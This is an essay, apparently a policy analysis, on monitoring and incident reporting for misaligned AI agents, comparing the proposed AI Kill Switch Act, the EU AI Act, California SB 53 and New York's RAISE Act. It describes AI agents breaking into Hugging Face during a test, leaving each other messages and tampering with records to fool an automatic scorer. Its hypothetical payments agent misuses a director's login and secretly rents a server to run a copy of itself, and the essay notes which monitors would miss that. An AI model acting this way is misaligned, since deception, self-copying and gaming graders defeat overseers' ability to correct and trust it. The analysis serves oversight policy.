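- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
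- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would then check that it had. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could still go to court. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

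These provisions are unusually well suited to misaligned agents. Most safeguards in this field began as defences against people, but the bill explicitly covers concealment and resistance by the system itself, and counts them as incidents even if no one has died or lost money. The requirement to preserve the weights is also sensible, since investigators will want to study a model that has deceived its developer.

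The bill's weakness is that an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means simulating an attack to find a system's flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach of Hugging Face began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill's sponsors present it as a response to that breach, but Lieu's published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed what had happened.

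A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's systems were live. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the agents were still within the test. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

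The revenue threshold could create a similar gap. If "such technology" means a particular model, a model released this year would escape the rules during its first months, when people know least about it, because it earned nothing last year. If the phrase means a whole product line, this problem disappears. A research model that nobody sells would probably fall outside the rules under either reading.

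As of the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, before the new Congress begins. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Even a corrected version of the bill would leave the hardest part, detecting incidents, to the companies. The government could order a shutdown only after someone had noticed an incident, so it couldn't respond to one that had been successfully concealed. Some operators also couldn't shut down a model without causing harm, for example if a hospital or a power company depended on it. The bill asks the department to consider this, and suggests moving such users to a backup or an earlier version of the system. An earlier version offers little protection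 if the flaw came from training that both versions share.

### Watching the payments agent

Request filters are unlikely to catch the accounts manager, because "pay this invoice" is a routine instruction for the agent. The payment log is more useful. A rule that flags the first payment to any new supplier would draw attention to the forged invoice, and the record of who gave the instruction would identify the manager. Suspending the agent stops its payments, but the firm also has to suspend the manager, who could otherwise use another agent or make the payments manually.

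If the same log flags changed account numbers, it catches the hijacker. The agent's chain of thought may also help, since an agent that has read a false notice often mentions using the new details. The firm has no guilty user to ban, but it can stop the agent within minutes of noticing the diversion. It should then check every payment made since the notice arrived, because the planted text may have affected more than one.

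Monitoring carries over best to the overreaching agent. Its use of the director's login is conspicuous, as is its reason, which today's models tend to write down. An automatic reviewer could hold the $60,000 payment before it left the account. This works only if the firm monitors the agent as well as its own users and network, and keeps the monitoring running during tests. An ordinary shutdown is enough, because the agent is trying to get its invoices paid and has made no preparations to survive.

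The deceptive agent makes eight small payments in eight months and may never write down what they are for. Monitoring constrains it only if the firm rebuilds the monitoring around evidence the agent doesn't produce, such as the hosting company's description of what it sold. Someone could then ask why a payments agent has a server. When the firm finds out that the server runs a copy of the agent, it should preserve the records and have the hosting company stop the server at the same moment it stops the agent, so that neither copy can react to the loss of the other.

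## Incident reporting

If a firm discovers that its payments agent has been secretly renting a server, an incident report can alert every other firm that uses the same model to check its own bills. The report comes too late to restrain the agent that caused the incident, but it can help many other firms fix the same problem.

Anthropic searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure and found break-ins by its own models. Without that disclosure, it might have found them much later or never.

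### From first clue to public account

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, uses "incident reporting" only for formal notifications to a government body. It uses "information sharing" for the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. An incident report doesn't help other operators if the government body doesn't share it.

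When the payments agent approves its own $60,000 payment, a useful report might travel like this:

1. Somebody notices, perhaps a clerk, the bank, or the finance director after landing.
2. The firm tells everyone the payment affects, including the bank, which may still be holding the money.
3. The firm tells the model's developer, who can check whether other customers' agents have done the same.
4. The firm or the developer notifies the government if a law requires it.
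5. One of them publishes enough detail for other operators to check their own agents.

The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA end with three steps in much the same order: "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly". The agencies also want organisations to set up a channel for reports from outsiders, since a victim may be the first to notice an incident. Responsibilities are less clear when the developer, operator and user are different parties. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST listed how to divide them among its topics for future work.

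In the Hugging Face case, each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not who it was, and had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI identified it. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning but didn't know about the break-in. A shared channel might have helped the companies identify the intruder sooner, if someone at OpenAI had thought to compare the evidence.

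Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance is written for the organisations that run the agents, and because its practices are voluntary, they give victims no right to information from the developer.

### One day for the break-in, ten weeks for the warnings

The public learned about the intrusion in stages, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, sets out along with what was still missing at the end:

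- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing its source.
- **21 July:** OpenAI took responsibility, a day after finding evidence that its own agents had done it.
- **29 July:** Hugging Face published a technical account, with lines of code and evidence from its systems.
- **5 August:** OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference about the agents' message board and the activity that had begun in May.
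- **26 August:** OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis.

OpenAI left the prompt it had given the agents out of its report. The omission matters because other developers would want to know whether their own test instructions could have the same effect.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in very quickly once it knew, but took much longer to disclose the warning signs. An internal team had seen the message board around 26 May, 71 days before the Black Hat talk. Forlini reports that OpenAI concedes it could have reacted sooner to some of these signs.

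The delay may not have been deliberate. The leaders of OpenAI's incident response didn't know about the message board in early July, so they couldn't have told anyone else about it. A duty to report such signs might have helped indirectly, by giving staff a reason to tell those leaders. If OpenAI had then warned other developers in June that agents were leaving each other messages in a shared software store, those developers could have checked their own stores for the same thing.

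### What triggers a duty to report

Most of the rules apply only after somebody has suffered harm. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty covers misuse and misalignment equally, because the definition depends only on the result, but it doesn't cover a deception that harms nobody.

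The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models adds deadlines for a first report: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company, so this part of the code was plainly written to cover misaligned models. However, the Act exempts most research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that the exemption covers a research model it never intends to release.

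California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and comes closer to naming deception as an incident in its own right. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by its potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
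- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring.

Only the last of these requires no harm. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exemption for evaluations is sensibly narrow. A developer has no duty to report a model that lies in a test of whether it will lie, but a model that deceives its developer during a test of hacking skill isn't exempt, because that test wasn't designed to elicit deception. The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act*, by comparison, would exempt anything that happens in "structured testing".

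A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

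*California SB 53* (2025, archived by AGORA) covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A more efficiently trained model could be just as capable and fall below this threshold. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definition of covered models by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

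The federal practices have the broadest reporting trigger but are the least binding. A control incident can happen during development or evaluation, and it "may or may not affect an external party". This was a change of direction for the US government. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) had offered a working definition for NIST that covered both misuse and malfunction and required that the AI system had "caused harm". Even in October, the agencies described the new term slightly differently. An NSA press release (2026) refers to actions "with real-world impacts", which an agent's failed plot inside a sandbox might not have.

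| Rule | Force and deadline | Does misuse count? | Does deception without harm count? | Are events in tests exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Act binding, code voluntary; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, if it leads to serious harm | Generally no, though the code covers a model copying out its own weights | Mostly, before release |
| California SB 53 | In force; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only after injury, death or catastrophic harm | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Deception is exempt only if the test was meant to elicit it |
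| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027; 72 hours | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
| US practices 8 to 10 | Voluntary | No, because a person instructed the agent | Yes, if it significantly breaks the operator's limits | No |

A separate US law, passed in 2022, covers cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, whatever their cause. Under its planned rule, companies would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was due in September but was still awaiting White House review in November, Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

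### Would the summer's incidents have counted?

California's law probably requires developers to report few agent incidents. The public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion mention no deaths or injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived their developer in the way the law describes. The agents tampered with records, but mainly to fool an automatic scorer. Whether that counts as deceiving the developer is open to argument, because a lawyer could treat the scorer as part of OpenAI's monitoring or as only a tool for grading tests. If the law did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report the intrusion, and it went public two weeks earlier. The signs from May and June are even less likely to have met the law's test for reporting.

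The law's deception trigger covers only deception of the model's developer. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's four incidents, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in them. It also doesn't apply to AISI's test, where the agent lied to a volunteer software maintainer.

The Binance theft far exceeded California's $1 billion threshold, but people carried it out with help from an AI tool. The law's category for autonomous theft covers only conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

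All the summer's test incidents fit the federal definition much better, since agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI went beyond what their operators had intended. The federal practices are voluntary, but an unusual provision in California's law could in principle make them binding on developers that choose to follow them. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if its standards are at least equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the designated guidance would then break state law by departing from it. The October practices would first have to meet California's conditions.

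### An investigation on the developer's terms

A company's own account of an incident is a weak basis for other people's decisions, because the company chooses what to look for and what to publish. OpenAI therefore invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. The three investigators received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw chain of thought, spoke to OpenAI staff and took no payment from the company. METR and Redwood called this access an excellent precedent.

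The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together in relation to the attack. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

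The dates an inquiry covers matter most for anyone worried about misalignment. Agents had been using message boards during training since May, and a developer would look to training for the origin of the behaviour. An inquiry limited to one week in July could describe the behaviour in detail but couldn't establish where it came from. OpenAI did trace it back to training, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of that.

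The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, whether the agent tried to deceive anyone, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause or only the symptom.

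To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. To be most thorough, they would also retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker, narrower inquiry first to give the public the basic facts. The July inquiry fits that description quite well, but the deeper investigation hasn't followed, at least not in public.

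Some critics doubt that METR and Redwood are the right investigators. Johnson reports complaints that AI companies rely too heavily on a small group of little-known nonprofits instead of established incident-response firms. Both kinds of expertise seem necessary, because a security firm is better placed to establish how an intruder got into a server but may have little experience of working out why a model tried to break in. The bigger weakness is that the developer chose the investigators and agreed the questions with them, whereas an aircraft maker can't limit the period that crash investigators examine.

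### What a report needs to contain

When a person misuses an agent, a good report describes the person and the method, listing the accounts, internet addresses and techniques so that other companies can block them. CISA's general form for cyber incidents is moving further in this direction. Mascellino reports that it now includes detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

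Most of this is little use for a misaligned agent, which has no account to ban and may use a different technique next time. Other operators need to know whether their own agents are likely to do the same thing. A report that helps them would include:

- **The exact model version**, and any models that share its training, so that operators know whether they have it.
- **The set-up**, including the prompt, the tools and the safeguards that were on. If the payments agent used the director's login only when someone gave it an impossible deadline, other firms can avoid such deadlines while they wait for a fix.
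- **The training history**, which can show whether the behaviour earned rewards and in which tasks.
- **The reasoning records**, because the same payment could be a mistake, an overreach or part of a longer plan.
- **Earlier near-misses**, which show whether the incident was a fluke.

California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could complete it honestly without naming the model version or mentioning how it was trained. The form is adequate for raising an alert, but someone would have to collect other details afterwards. Much of that information would have to come from the developer, since a firm that rents a model can't see the model's training history and may not see all of its reasoning.

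### Counting the attempts that failed

If an expired password stops the payments agent from using the finance director's login, the firm loses nothing and will probably forget the near-miss. But suppose 10,000 firms run copies of the same agent, and each sees one such attempt every five years. Together they see 2,000 a year, or more than five a day. Within a week, anyone collecting their reports would have dozens of nearly identical cases and could tell the developer that its model tries to log in with other people's passwords. A single firm would see about two cases in a decade, too few to reveal the pattern.

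There is some evidence that collecting incidents across companies works. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed non-public information. The incidents included sandbox escapes, invented results and attempts to hide what the agents had done, so the report gave readers fair warning of what happened that summer.

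The federal practices define near-misses and recommend that organisations set criteria for them. California's law has no such category. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) goes further than either. It would have developers write a "national security case", an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, and report any event that weakens a claim in it within 24 hours of discovering the event. For example, a developer that had claimed its model was safe because it behaved well in tests would have to report finding that the model recognised most of the tests, even if nobody had suffered harm and no agent had broken a rule. A government agency could then investigate and require other developers to strengthen their security too.

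This trigger is the best one discussed here for a deceptive model because it doesn't require catching the model while it misbehaves. But it depends on developers making specific claims, since a developer that promised only to take safety seriously would never have anything to report. A rule this broad could also overwhelm the agency with trivial reports, so the agency would need a way to rank them. The federal agencies haven't yet worked out how to do that for control incidents either.

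### Why companies stay quiet

An incident report can become evidence in a lawsuit or prompt headlines about the company that sent it, and a more candid report may harm the company more. Companies therefore have a good reason to interpret every reporting trigger narrowly, and vague phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" make this easy.

The usual way to encourage companies to report incidents is to keep the reports confidential. California exempts them from its public records law and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Confidentiality should help, but it also keeps the details from people who could use them. The state can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Other developers aren't on that list, but they will get an annual summary with the names removed, starting in 2027. An incident that happens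 just after one summary could take a year to reach them.

Aviation has found a better balance. US pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A similar scheme for AI could protect developers from penalties when they promptly report a near-miss, while leaving them fully liable for harm and for anything they hide. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. Protection from penalties makes much more sense if the purpose is to learn from incidents than if it is to compensate victims.

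Reports also understate how much of agents' misbehavior is deception, because operators notice deception less often. Suppose 100 agents overreach in a year and ten others deceive their operators over a long period. Operators notice 90 of the overreaching agents but only one of the deceptive ones. About 1% of the reported agents would then be deceptive, compared with about 9% of all the misaligned agents. A low number of reported deceptions is therefore weak evidence that deception is rare, and governments shouldn't relax their rules because of it. The distortion would shrink if operators regularly searched old records for deception and reported what they found.

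The hardest problem is that people can learn from an accident only if they survive it and are still in a position to learn. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) considers cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results. If the first such case were irreversible, even an excellent report on it would be worthless. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* makes the related point that countries must start cooperating early enough for containment to be possible.

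Reporting near-misses lets people learn from a serious accident before it happens. I find this convincing for overreaching agents, whose small failures look like their large ones. It is less convincing for a capable deceptive agent, which might produce no near-misses until it acted. In that case, reporting would offer little protection, and we would have to rely more on safeguards that work in advance.

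### Who would hear about the payments agent?

Reporting the accounts manager's fraud works much as it did before agents existed. The firm tells the bank and the police, and a warning about the invented supplier helps other firms reject its invoices. The prospect of a police report may also deter other managers, but this deterrence works only on people. The AI laws add nothing here, since a forged $45,000 invoice falls far below their thresholds.

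A report on the hijacking is most useful if it goes to other firms quickly and includes the text of the false notice, so that they can search their mailboxes for it. Because an outsider instructed the agent, the hijacking isn't a control incident under the federal definition, and the firm should report it through the ordinary channels for cybercrime.

Incident reporting would also work for the overreaching agent if the reporting process were redesigned. The $60,000 approval is a control incident, but no rule in the table requires the firm to report it to anyone, and a customer's fraud form has no field for a model version or a chain of thought. The developer is the most important recipient, because it can look for the same behaviour in other customers' agents and correct it in training. A simple form for reporting to the developer, with room for failed attempts, would cost very little.

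Reporting does nothing about the deceptive agent during the eight months when the firm suspects nothing. After that, one report could expose every copy renting a server the same way, so reporting also carries over if rebuilt. But California's deception trigger wouldn't cover this case, because the agent hid the server from its operator and the law mentions only deception of the developer.
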